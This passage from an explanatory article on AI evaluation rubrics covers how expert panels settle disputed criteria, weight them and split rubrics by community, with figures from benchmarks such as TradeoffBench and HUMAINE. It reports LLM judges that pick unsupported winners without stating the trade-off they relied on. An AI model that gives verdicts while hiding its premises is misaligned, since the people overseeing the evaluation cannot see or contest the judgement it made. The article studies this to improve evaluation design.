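If each of PRBench's 19,356 criteria received one verdict, the experts rejected about 1,180, or slightly more than one per task. Akyürek and colleagues don't say whether anyone corrected, deleted or kept these criteria.

Whether the rejected criteria stayed in the rubric affects what the benchmark measures. If they stayed, models are scored on requirements that a qualified expert considered unjustified, but if they were removed, one validator could overrule both the author and the editor. Neither policy is obviously wrong, since a validator may have caught a legal error or may simply practise law differently. The validators' written reasons would help distinguish these cases, so a project that collects them should publish them beside the criteria.

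The 93.9% also doesn't mean that experts agree on how to score answers, since their kappa was only 0.589 when they marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, all ten physicians could accept a criterion about asking the father first but disagree about whether an answer that says "some people like to know where they stand" meets it.

The two figures are on different scales as well. By writing a criterion, its author has already accepted it, so the author's side of the comparison is always "yes". With a validator who says "yes" 93.9% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is also 93.9%, and kappa comes out at zero:

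$$\kappa = \frac{0.939 - (1 \times 0.939 + 0 \times 0.061)}{1 - 0.939} = 0$$

This doesn't mean that the validators disagreed with the authors, because kappa is uninformative when one side never says "no". The 93.9% therefore can't be converted into a number comparable with 0.589.

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, found a similar gap between agreeing on a rubric and agreeing on scores. Their panel of 23 experts revised a rubric for health AI over three rounds of emails and tracked changes. The team had defined agreement as the absence of substantive objections, and the third round produced none. When 15 clinicians then applied the rubric in four settings, pairs chose the same point on a four-point scale only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the setting. Merging the scale into "agree" and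 "disagree" raised this to between 59.3% and 79.6%. All the panelists were also investigators on the study, and "no objections" is an easier standard to meet than active support.

A ruling on whether a criterion belongs therefore settles only part of a dispute. Whoever makes the ruling should also grade two or three borderline answers and attach them to the criterion, so that judges can see how to apply it.

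### A separate adjudicator

Authors and editors have a stake in their own wording. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave the final ruling to other people. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals worked on the benchmark's 6,411 criteria:

| Role | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Set the scope and the principles for writing criteria | 2 |
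| Wrote the criteria | 7 |
| Checked the evidence and whether it applied to the case | 3 |
| Ruled on disputed criteria | 2 |

Everyone involved declared any conflicts of interest concerning the AI models, related products and the organizations that write medical guidelines. A clinician with a direct conflict on a criterion took no part in the final ruling on it. This is useful because a physician who helped to write a guideline has a reason to defend it. But with only two adjudicators, one withdrawal leaves the decision to a single person, so a project with many conflicts needs a few reserve adjudicators.

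The adjudicators could also rely on more than their own opinions, because every criterion containing a medical claim is linked to a specific passage in a specific version of a source. The reviewers also checked whether each cited guideline applied to the patient's age, symptoms, test method and country. When guidelines conflicted, they compared the patients and conditions each one covered, and independent experts ruled on whatever was still unclear. If a guideline changes, the team can find every criterion that depends on it, although Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this with a real revision.

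These links show why a criterion was included, but not why another was left out. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many criteria were in dispute or how the adjudicators ruled, so readers can't tell whether one school of medical opinion usually lost.

Evidence of this kind can settle part of the dispute about the daughter's father. It can establish what the law requires. Guidelines might also differ by country, with one supporting C4 and another C5, so the physicians would need to know where the daughter lives. If they still disagree once they know, the adjudicator has to make a value judgement, because no guideline can prove how much weight a family's wishes deserve.

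The main objection to adjudication is that the adjudicator's view becomes the standard, so everyone who later agrees with it looks accurate, even though a second adjudicator might have ruled differently. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in chatbots' medical answers, tested this by giving some passages to two adjudicators. They agreed so little that the study recommends treating their rulings as one more perspective on the data rather than as the truth. Rubric authors can run the same test with little extra work by sending a sample of disputes to a second adjudicator who hasn't seen the first one's rulings. If the two often differ, the rubric depends heavily on who adjudicates.

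It also helps to narrow the question. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics research benchmark, sends a grading dispute to an adjudicator only if it could affect the result. The adjudicator receives the exact point in dispute, along with the full rubric, the evidence and the earlier decisions. The same approach suits disputes about criteria. "Should an answer lose a point if it doesn't suggest asking the father first?" is much easier to rule on than "Is C4 a good criterion?"

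### Two models argue about the criteria

Expert time is expensive, so some developers have language models reconcile disagreements instead. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tests how well AI agents write software documentation. One model researched each task and drafted a rubric, and a model from a different family audited it. When they disagreed, each had to cite specific evidence, such as a line of code, a test or a comment from a maintainer (someone who runs the software project). They revised or removed criteria that neither could justify. The debate ended when the auditor accepted the rubric or the exchange reached a set limit. The longest debate that Liu and colleagues inspected ran to 28 messages after the opening audit.

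One debate was about a tool that had been updated to accept several inputs at once. The draft rubric expected the documentation to explain that the tool leaves web addresses unchanged. Both models agreed that it does, but the auditor considered the detail too minor for the second-lowest of four priority levels. The author replied that most of the sample answers had mentioned it. The auditor pointed out that the original request and its tests were about local files, and that the draft scoring guide already allowed a good answer to omit the detail. The author then conceded and moved the criterion to the lowest level.

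This is a better record than most human panels leave, because a reader can see both arguments and why one side conceded. The stakes were small, however, since the benchmark's final score gives all non-critical criteria equal weight, so the new priority level didn't by itself change anyone's score.

Liu and colleagues had practical reasons for not relying on the maintainers alone. A maintainer took between 30 minutes and an hour to write one rubric, and maintainers had different priorities. One wanted each page to be self-contained, while another preferred to introduce details gradually. Liu and colleagues call both preferences defensible, but with only one maintainer per project, the standard would have varied between projects. They therefore based the rubrics on a single set of writing principles that experts had reviewed.

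They then compared the models' rubrics with criteria that maintainers had approved independently for 23 tasks.

| Maintainers' criteria | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the models' rubrics | 220 | 90.9% |
| Missing from them | 17 | 7.0% |
| In conflict with them | 5 | 2.1% |

This is a good result for technical documentation. The two sets of rubrics also gave the same ranking for 85.0% of pairs of answers to the same task. The models' rubrics contained 137 criteria that the maintainers' lacked, but 76 of these were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. The 22 missing or conflicting criteria deserve the most attention, because some may reflect a project's legitimate preferences rather than mistakes.

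The rule about evidence would be harder to apply to the daughter's question, because a physician who thinks that families should hear first has nothing to cite like the line of code that can settle a software debate. If the models withdrew every criterion without such evidence, they might delete both C4 and C5, or keep whichever has more published support in the languages they read best.

A discussion simulated by models is also a poor substitute for one between experts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts labelled a set of remarks, disagreed on 336 of them and then agreed on a final label for each. Models that simulated the discussion, starting from the experts' first labels, reached the experts' final label only about half the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two first labels, picking one of those labels at random would have matched them about as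 often. Telling the models to play the two experts didn't help.

### Discussion in rounds

A face-to-face discussion lets dissenters explain their views, but it also favours senior or confident people. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, a review of expert panels on animal welfare, warns that a stated consensus may reflect the views of the most opinionated or domineering members. One remedy it describes is to have everyone score alone before the meeting, then discuss the scores and report the median without trying to reach a consensus.

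In the Delphi method, each expert rates every item alone. The organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings, often with the reasons, and the experts rate the items again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what medical trials should measure, Dalkey and Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), for example, senior software engineers spent three rounds ranking pieces of code by how easy they were to understand, and the researchers used the final ranking as an approximation of the truth.

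The result of a Delphi panel depends heavily on how the organizer runs the rounds. Soylu, Kıyak and colleagues (2026), in *Expert‐validated criteria for evaluating 2D anatomical images*, began with 70 possible criteria for judging pictures used in anatomy teaching. Twenty experts rated them from 1 to 5, and the research team kept the 34 whose average reached the cutoff it had set in advance for each topic, between 4.0 and 4.5. In the second round, the experts could reword or remove those 34, but they didn't rate the other 36 again. They also didn't see the first round's statistics, because the researchers wanted to discourage conformity. Withholding the statistics protected the experts' independence but removed the feedback that normally lets Delphi panelists learn from one another.

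By contrast, *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* describes a Delphi study that reworded unclear items and brought every item back for the second round, including those that had missed its 80% threshold. The study noted items that failed again but left them out of the recommendations. This is fairer to a minority, whose view is considered again and at least mentioned if it loses.

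People also drop out between rounds. Only 15 of Soylu and colleagues' 20 experts completed the second one. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an article on the weaknesses of Delphi studies, warns that those who leave may be more likely to dissent, and that few studies report the effect. Suppose 15 of 20 experts support a criterion. If the five opponents leave, support rises from 75% to 100% though nobody has changed their mind. There is no evidence that this happened in Soylu and colleagues' study, but organizers can rule it out by reporting how those who left had voted.

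Anonymity only partly protects against deference, because panelists who can see affiliations may still defer to a prestigious institution. The organizer's summary can also influence the result. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) points out that a panel's answers may converge on general statements that leave out the conditions and caveats experts had in mind. For example, a physician might write "tell the family first, if the father has asked them to handle his affairs", and the organizer might shorten this to "involve the family". Everyone can accept the shorter version, but it omits the physician's distinctive advice to tell the family first and the condition attached to it.

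For the ten physicians, the best outcome would be a criterion that nobody had proposed before the discussion. Someone might suggest asking the father how much he wants to know and who should be with him when he hears it. Physicians on both sides could support that, and a vote on C4 and C5 would not have produced it. A worse outcome would be for the three in the minority to join the other seven without anyone offering a new reason. They may have changed their minds, or they may have got tired of arguing. The organizer should ask everyone who switches what persuaded them.

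### What to write in the decision log

A later author can see from the physicians' votes that C5 lost, but also needs to know why and whether the reason still applies. A usable decision log therefore records the disputed text, who held which view, the ruling and the reason for it. In the hypothetical entry below, a lead physician ruled on C5 after a discussion.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Disputed text | C5, second draft: "presents telling the family first as a good course" |
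| Who held what | For: physicians 3, 6 and 9. Against: the other seven |
| Main argument for | Some patients expect their relatives to hear first and to decide how to tell them |
| Main argument against | The father may not want his family to discuss his illness before he knows about it |
| Ruling | Leave C5 out and keep C4 |
| Reason | The chatbot will launch only in a country where doctors normally tell the patient first |
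| Who ruled | Physician 1, who had voted for C4; no financial conflicts |
| When to reconsider | Before launching in any other country |

The reason is the most important line. This one has a clear limit, so a team preparing the chatbot for another country would know to reopen the question, whereas a later author would learn nothing from "The panel reached consensus". If the ruling rests on a value judgement, the log should record that, because readers may otherwise assume that the losing side had its facts wrong.

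The log should keep the original positions even when the two sides later agree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters who differ by at least two points exchange written justifications and agree on a final score, which may differ from both original scores. They record the final score with its rationale. If a project kept only that record, a compromise of 2 between ratings of 1 and 3 would look the same as two initial ratings of 2. One-point differences don't trigger a discussion, but the benchmark also tracks them in case they reveal a systematic bias. A rubric panel can check its rulings for a similar pattern by counting how often each physician is on the losing side. If physicians 3, 6 and 9 lose nearly every dispute about families, the rulings have excluded a consistent point of view, even if each ruling seemed reasonable when the lead physician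 made it.

A log makes a loss visible and easier to reverse, but it doesn't change the score. Until someone acts on the entry above, training on this rubric will still discourage answer Y, including for a daughter whose father would have wanted his family to hear first.

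## Deciding how much each criterion counts

The ten physicians could agree on the criteria and on which ones each answer meets, and still disagree about which answer is best when different criteria favor different answers.

Raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better overall. In MultiPref, a collection of paired AI answers, four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then said which answer was better overall. Pan and colleagues found 73 pairs on which all four people agreed, for each criterion, which answer was ahead or that the two were level. In 23 of these pairs, each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, and raters split over which answer was better overall on seven of the 23. No such split occurred on the other 50 pairs, where the criteria didn't conflict.

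Weights settle such conflicts in advance. Pan and colleagues' study, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, examines what happens when nobody has set them.

### A travel question with two winners

Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two. Answer B makes one short recommendation.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
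|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | meets | – | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | meets | – | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | – | meets | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | – | meets | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A wins 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second, B wins by the same margin. The rubric lists the criteria without ranking them, so it permits both weightings and gives no reason to prefer either answer.

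Pan and colleagues turn this into a rule: a rubric supports a winner only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer. Let $x_k$ be 1 if only A meets criterion *k*, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. For a set *W* of permitted weightings, A's lead lies between these two values:

$$\left[\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

A wins if its smallest possible lead over B is above zero, and B wins if A's largest possible lead is below zero. Otherwise the rubric supports no winner. In the travel example, A's lead can be anything from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither wins.

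If the author permits any weighting that gives every criterion some weight, the rule becomes what economists call strict Pareto dominance: one answer beats another only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. Suppose the daughter's rubric contains all five criteria. Answer Z beats X and Y because it meets every criterion they meet and one more, and both of them beat the evasive W. Only the comparison between X and Y is undecided, so the physicians can rank most of the answers without agreeing on any weights.

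This works only if each side gives the other's criterion some weight, however small. If the seven physicians give C5 (telling the family first) a weight of zero, Z and X tie under their weighting, so the two sides no longer agree that Z is better than X.

### Judges that supply the missing trade-off

Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without stating the trade-off behind the choice. The verdict overrides anyone on the panel who would have made the opposite trade-off, and leaves no record that they were overridden.

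To measure how often it happens, they built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as additions and unit conversions. Its five yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In the most tightly controlled test, the judges received a correct list of which answer was ahead on each criterion instead of the answers themselves. They were told to return "underdetermined" if each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

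Six models judged the pairs without first reasoning in writing. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict, but on the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they picked an unsupported winner from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. In 577 cases across the six models, a model chose the same answer in both orders, and each time it followed the banned majority rule by picking the answer that was ahead on more criteria. Many other choices depended on the order. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer came first, both times.

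Reasoning nearly eliminated the fault. Three models judged every possible pattern of five criteria, and they picked an unsupported winner 2,075 times with reasoning off and in 2 of 9,720 judgments with it on. But reasoning can only help a judge follow a rule if someone has written it down.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers to 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state the premise it relied on. The prompt allowed it to choose, but a reader of those 119 verdicts couldn't tell that it had made a trade-off.

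| Criteria on which each answer was ahead | Cases | GPT-6.1-sol named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the count was uneven and the model named a winner, it chose the answer with the higher count. A judge that counts criteria gives the most influence to whoever writes the most of them. If the seven physicians split "ask the father first" into three criteria and the other three physicians keep theirs as one, X leads Y three to one, although nobody's opinion has changed.

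TradeoffBench's tasks are artificial, and GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise more often when judging real answers. On the 73 MultiPref pairs, again shown in both orders, it reported a conflict and named a winner in 36 cases. It stated its premise in 29 of them and left it out in six, and one was unclear.

Some developers deliberately leave the weighing to the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions in two ways. One used a weighted sum of the criteria, with weights of 1.0 for essential ones, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The other had the judge read the whole rubric with its importance labels and give a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating produced the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret,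 and leave the choice to practitioners. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also has its judges read the whole rubric and return one score.

The drawback is that the panel can't find out what weights the judge used, and the judge may not have used consistent weights. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4o mini's own marks on the criteria explained 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's explained only 10%. Both models are old, but the panel can run the same check on a current judge by having it mark each criterion as well as the whole answer, then testing whether any weighting of the criterion marks accounts for the overall marks.

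### Judges that settle the meaning of a word

Vague wording similarly leaves a judge to decide what a criterion means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses disputed terms, such as "legitimate viewpoints", from a rubric that OpenAI wrote to detect political bias in ChatGPT. When a word has several distinct meanings, a definition can specify which one applies. "Harmful", for example, may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A definition helps less when the word's boundaries are blurred. Even if everyone knows that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, the judge must still decide how much distress counts as harm.

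The judge's interpretation of a criterion can affect scores as a weight does, without being visible in the rubric. Suppose all ten physicians accept the criterion "acts in the father's interest" and give it ten points, but seven think it is in his interest to hear the truth first and three think it is in his interest to have his family prepare him. The physicians appear to agree on both the criterion and its weight, but the judge's interpretation determines which answer gets the ten points.

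Agreement among judges wouldn't remove the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites an experiment in which separately trained models applied the written principles Anthropic uses to train its models. They disagreed about what counts as a benefit to humanity in 85% of scenarios. The paper argues that if they had all agreed, the choice of meaning would have been harder to notice but no more legitimate.

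Rewording a criterion can reveal that a judge is uncertain how to mark it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, gave the judge each criterion in six wordings and reduced the criterion's weight if the marks changed. This improved agreement with human preferences on five benchmarks. In their example, an anxious person asks how to handle an interview, and the judge wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone. With equal weights, that one mark makes the curt answer beat a warm and practical one by four criteria to three.

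Giving less weight to a doubtful mark can be sensible, but as a general policy it reduces the influence of tone and other subjective qualities, however important the panel thinks they are. Filtering out criteria on which judges disagree has the same drawback. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation system that sends a case back to the people who wrote the policy when paraphrases produce different verdicts. Sending a contested criterion back to the panel in the same way is better than reducing its weight, because the panel can then choose what the criterion means.

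### Whose marks go into the formula

Even when a rubric states its trade-off rule, the verdict depends on how the judge marks each criterion. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning models the strict Pareto rule and the 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four annotators saw a conflict between criteria. Under that rule, the models should have named no winner for these pairs. GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of its 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. Every one of these verdicts was correct under the rule given the model's own marks, which differed from the annotators' and showed no conflict.

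Raters also differ in the marks they give. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons on which a rater had chosen an overall winner, and applied the Pareto rule to that rater's own marks. The result contradicted the rater's choice 0.6% of the time, but this rose to 28.8% when they used the average marks of the other three raters instead.

Averaging is one possible cause, since it can merge distinct opinions into a compromise that nobody holds. A test of this used one other rater's marks on 2,175 comparisons that all three versions could decide.

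| Marks used | Contradicted the rater's overall choice |
|---|---|
| The rater's own | 0.6% |
| One other rater's | 29.9% |
| The average of the other three | 27.1% |

A single peer's marks did as badly as the average, so the problem comes from using other people's marks at all. The 0.6% probably looks better than it should, because someone who has already decided on a winner may give it higher marks on every criterion. Even so, the gap suggests that the right weights for a person or community may still produce the wrong winner if an outsider supplies the marks.

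### Averaging the panel's weights

The easiest way to set weights is to ask each panel member for a number for each criterion and take the mean. If each physician gives one point to every criterion they want and none to the others, C1 to C5 get weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Method | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority inclusion (C1 to C4, one point each) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
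| Averaged weights (C1 to C5) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

This treats the minority better. With C5 in the rubric, Y no longer ties with the evasive W, and only Z, which presents both options, gets full marks. Under group relative policy optimization, *A* for answer Y would be about −0.5, compared with −1 under majority inclusion, so training would still discourage the minority's advice, but less strongly.

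Even that improvement depends on which answers the model writes. If a group contains only answers like X and Y in equal numbers, dividing by the standard deviation rescales any gap between their scores to the same size. *A* is then +1 for X and −1 for Y, whether C4 outweighs C5 by 0.7 to 0.3 or by 0.51 to 0.49. A view with a small weight can therefore affect a test score slightly but have no effect on training.

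An average also conceals how the panel divided, so the author should publish each member's weights, just as with votes.

Giving every criterion the same weight avoids arguments about weights but can produce silly results. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it includes a heading and a friendly closing.

To address this, the paper has a model compare two criteria at a time and pick the one that matters more for the question. The method presents every pair in both orders and ignores preferences that change with the order. It then converts each remaining preference into a fixed ratio and finds the weights that best fit all the ratios (formally, the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix). For example, if the model prefers safety to cost, cost to style and safety to style, and each preference becomes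 a ratio of 2, then safety, cost and style get weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

On six benchmarks, these weights matched human preferences better than equal weights did. But each benchmark labels only one answer in each pair as preferred, so weights that suited a dissenting minority would count as an error. The model also determines how important each criterion is, unless the panel makes the comparisons itself. A panel may find it easier to say which of two criteria matters more than to assign points to each, but ten criteria make 45 pairs to compare.

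If the comparisons run in a circle, with safety ranked above cost, cost above style and style above safety, no set of weights can reproduce them. The method then prompts the model to compare the criteria again. Repeating the comparisons may not help with a panel, because majority votes can run in a circle even when every member is consistent. Voting on criteria separately can misrepresent a panel in a similar way.

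It is unclear how much this effort improves the scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria fixed, varied how their scores were combined, and found no consistent improvement. One reweighting scheme raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with one judge. Weights can change which answer wins only when criteria conflict, and in many comparisons they don't. A panel with limited time should focus on the weights of criteria that conflict on real answers, such as C4 and C5, and leave the other weights roughly equal.

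A criterion's weight in the rubric may also differ from its influence in practice. Some training systems score each criterion by the judge's confidence that an answer meets it, instead of a plain yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and the average for answers that don't. If the gap is 0.8 for C4 and 0.2 for C5, because the judge recognizes the majority's advice more easily, C4 has four times the influence of C5 when their weights are equal.

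Rescaling the scores so that every gap is the same size can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true answers, the share of answer groups that a Mistral judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise around it. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers. A panel that has negotiated a balance between C4 and C5 should at least measure the gap each one produces on sample answers before training begins.

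### Declaring a permitted range

A panel can set the lowest and highest weights it would accept for each criterion, instead of a single weight, and name a winner only when the same model wins under every weighting in that range. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared AI models on task performance, communication style, interaction and trust (which includes ethics and safety), and also picked an overall winner. The table covers 30,425 comparisons. The last column counts only cases where the person picked a winner.

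| Permitted weights | Comparisons decided | Verdicts that contradicted the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights (strict Pareto) | 78.0% | 0.87% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 for each criterion | 80.5% | 0.97% |
| At least 0.10 each; at most 0.55 for trust and 0.40 for the others | 79.7% | 0.92% |
| Exactly 0.25 for each criterion | 87.8% | 1.94% |

If each of the four weights is between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that is ahead on three criteria and behind on one always wins. In the worst case, the criterion it is behind on weighs 0.40 and the other three weigh 0.20 each, so it still leads by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it is ahead on two, behind on one and level on the fourth, the worst case is a tie, so the rule doesn't determine a winner.

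This raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points. Of the new verdicts, 3.9% contradicted the person's choice, compared with 0.9% under strict Pareto. The new verdicts were too few to change the overall error rate much, so an author should report their error rate separately.

Moving from that range to exactly equal weights decided many more cases, but the extra verdicts disagreed with people much more often. Of the 2,002 that could be checked against a person's choice, 263 (13%) contradicted it.

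A range of weights can also give one criterion priority. When trust could weigh up to 0.55, the range decided 518 of the three-against-one conflicts. It left 238 undecided because trust was the lone criterion on one side, and at 0.55 it outweighs the other three, which then total 0.45. This range made 14 fewer errors than the symmetrical one and decided slightly fewer comparisons.

For a panel, a natural range of weights includes each member's weighting and all mixtures of them. Because the score is a weighted sum, a verdict holds across that range exactly when it holds under each member's weights. The panel therefore names a winner only when all its members would choose the same one, and one person with extreme weights can block many verdicts. Setting a separate minimum and maximum for each criterion is even stricter, because a verdict must then also hold for combinations of weights that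 nobody proposed.

Members who can't put numbers on their priorities can choose between sample answers instead. If someone prefers a truthful but less helpful answer to a helpful but less truthful one, that choice rules out some weightings. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier choices from each. For all but two raters, they found weights consistent with the rater's choices. The resulting ranges of weights decided another 2.3% of comparisons, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts that could be checked were wrong. Using up to eight choices did no better. Sample choices are a good way to start a discussion about weights, but a handful isn't enough to set them.

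### Vetoes and priority orders

Under any ordinary weighted sum, enough points elsewhere can make up for a serious failure. In the haemophilia example, an answer that mentioned fluids and the right dose but never told the clinician to call for help would earn 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 points out of 25, or 0.20. A veto prevents this by multiplying the whole score by zero when an answer fails a mandatory criterion:

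$$s = G \times \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*G* is 1 if the answer passes every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, scores answers this way. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar product to stop models from collecting points with tricks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives each group of criteria a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. An answer that triggers the clause loses all credit for that group but keeps its points from other groups.

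Under a priority order, lesser criteria count only after an answer has met the essential ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. An author limited to ordinary positive weights can give a criterion priority by assigning it more points than all the lesser criteria combined. But on a scale that stops at 10, like PRBench's, eleven one-point details outweigh even the most important criterion.

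Some evidence suggests that strict rules of this kind work better in training than blended scores. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) used rubrics only to accept or reject groups of answers, and compared this with adding the rubric's score to the main reward. The accept-or-reject version did better on paragraph revision and medical questions, but the rubric checks had little effect on a contracts task.

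Vetoes suit errors that everyone on the panel would condemn, such as recommending a dangerous dose, but they are a poor way to settle a dispute over values. If the physicians made C4 mandatory, answer Y would fall from 0.75 under majority inclusion to zero, and if they made both C4 and C5 mandatory, only Z would earn any points. Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a perfect answer on each of three mandatory criteria, about 14% of perfect answers will score zero.

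### Returning no winner

A panel that can't agree on weights, a range or a veto can report the comparison between X and Y as undecided. This result is usable in a test as long as the developer publishes the share of undecided comparisons beside the scores. Otherwise a model could look good because most of its contested answers weren't counted.

The undecided cases are also good ones for experts to review. In HUMAINE, 2,222 of the equal-weight verdicts did not hold across the full range of weights from 0.20 to 0.40. These were 8% of all equal-weight verdicts but contained 54% of the errors. A statistical model trained on earlier errors found about as many errors when it selected the same number of cases for review, but training it required people's past choices, while using the range requires only the marks on each criterion.

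Some training methods make it harder to leave a question open. A method that learns from pairs of answers can skip the comparison between X and Y and still learn that Z is better than both. Group relative policy optimization needs a score for every answer, including X and Y. Equal weights for C4 and C5 would make X and Y tie, so training would not directly favor either. But equal weights imply that the two criteria are equally important, which none of the ten physicians believes. The decision log should record the equal weights as a compromise, along with the weights each physician wanted.

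## Writing separate rubrics for different people or communities

If the developer writes two rubrics, the physicians don't have to compromise over C4 (asking the father first) and C5 (telling the family first). One rubric is for grading answers for families who expect the patient to hear first, and the other is for families who expect relatives to hear first.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the units. A rubric can belong to a person, to a persona (an invented profile, such as "anxious relative with no medical training") or to a community.
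2. Split the criteria. Those that every unit accepts form a shared core, and each contested criterion goes only to the units that want it.
3. Write each unit's own criteria, or infer them from data.
4. Decide how the system will pick a rubric when a user arrives.

For the daughter's question, C1 to C3 form the core, and each group adds the criterion it wants.

| Rubric | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
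|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father first (C1 to C3, plus C4) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Family first (C1 to C3, plus C5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

X now scores higher than Y under one group's rubric and lower under the other's. The father-first rubric is the same list that majority inclusion produced, but the three dissenters now have their own.

Answer Z, which presents both options, ties for first place under each rubric. This works for a group that merely prefers its own option. A group that thinks the other option is wrong can add a criterion that subtracts a point from answers that present it. Z then falls to 0.75, the same score as the evasive answer W, and an answer that gives only the other group's advice falls to 0.50.

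As with group-aware consensus, the author should count support within each group before putting a criterion in the core. If the two people who object to C3 both belong to the group of three, C3 shouldn't be in the core.

Training with two rubrics works only if the model can tell which one applies. Suppose the daughter's prompt never changes, and the developer grades answers with the father-first rubric 70% of the time and the family-first rubric 30% of the time. Under group relative policy optimization, the advantage *A* averages +0.4 for X and −0.4 for Y, so the model learns to give the minority's advice less often to everyone. The training prompts have to contain a cue, such as a sentence about what the father has said he wants.

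### How small the units should be

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) argues for the community as a middle ground between a single standard for everyone, which pushes minority norms aside, and a separate model for each person, which is expensive and needs more data than most people leave.

Even one person may need more than one rubric. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants technical terms when she is studying for a medical exam but plain language when she is the patient. A rubric learned from her study sessions would wrongly reward technical language in an emergency.

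Larger groups have the opposite problem, because their members disagree. Johnson and colleagues held separate workshops for three communities but still left out features that people within a community disputed. The researchers treated participants as experts in their own experience, which avoided the common mistake of treating them as representatives of everyone who shares their background.

### Rubrics that users write themselves

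The most direct way to learn what someone wants is to have them write the criteria. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *iRULER*. A user fills in a table of criteria, performance levels and weights, and a language model grades the draft against a "rubric of rubrics", which checks whether the criteria fit the task and whether the levels are distinct and clearly described. The user can click on any grade to see the reasons for it, or ask for a rewritten rubric that would earn a higher grade.

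In the main test, 36 people, nearly all students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. Each person worked with one of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback on the draft | Average score of the finished rubrics (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| General comments and an overall score | 78.4 |
| Grades on each point, without explanations | 79.7 |
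| Grades with reasons and suggested rewrites | 86.3 |

The rubric of rubrics that guided the users was also used to produce these scores, which gives the full tool an advantage. The gap was similar when a model scored the rubrics without the rubric of rubrics, but no human expert rated them.

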